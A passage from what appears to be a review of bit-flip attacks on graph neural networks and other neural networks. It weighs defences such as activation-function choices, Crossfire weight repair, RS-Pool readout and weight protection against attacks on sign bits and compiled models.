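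However, the counts of separated graphs may overstate the benefit of SiLU. SiLU returns about −4 × 10^(−8) for an input of −20 and about −3 × 10^(−12) for −30. The experiment counts these outputs as different because they are distinct in 32-bit arithmetic. A network that also stores its intermediate results in int8 would normally round both to zero, which is what ReLU outputs for these inputs.

Kummer and colleagues leave the effects of training on these results to future work. A defender has to choose the activation function and the features before training, whereas Crossfire can protect a network that is already trained. A defender could combine the two approaches, although Crossfire's pruning removes some of the additional weights that the recommended features are meant to provide.

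### Defences published since

Newer work on graph networks changes the architecture instead of repairing weights. The RS-Pool readout by Ennadir and colleagues, for example, limits the effect of IBFA on some datasets but does not detect or reverse any flips. *Ralts*, by Zou and Wu, proposes robust aggregation against bit flips, but it addresses accidental hardware faults, not flips in bits that an attacker has chosen to cause the most harm.

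Other defences are for neural networks in general. *ObfusBFA* (2025) aims to protect them against several types of bit flip attack. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack on sign bits that fully or largely bypasses the existing defences it was tested against. Defenders can also use this attack's ranking of weights to choose which weights to protect. Protecting about 1% of the weights removed all the damage that Rakin and colleagues' bit search did to ResNet-18, but only a little more than half of the damage to MobileNet-V2.

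Chen, Yuan and colleagues examined models that a compiler has turned into standalone programs. They found that defences designed for models running in software such as PyTorch cannot protect these programs, because compilation creates new targets for bit flips. Restoring all the weights would not help if the attacker had changed the code that uses them.
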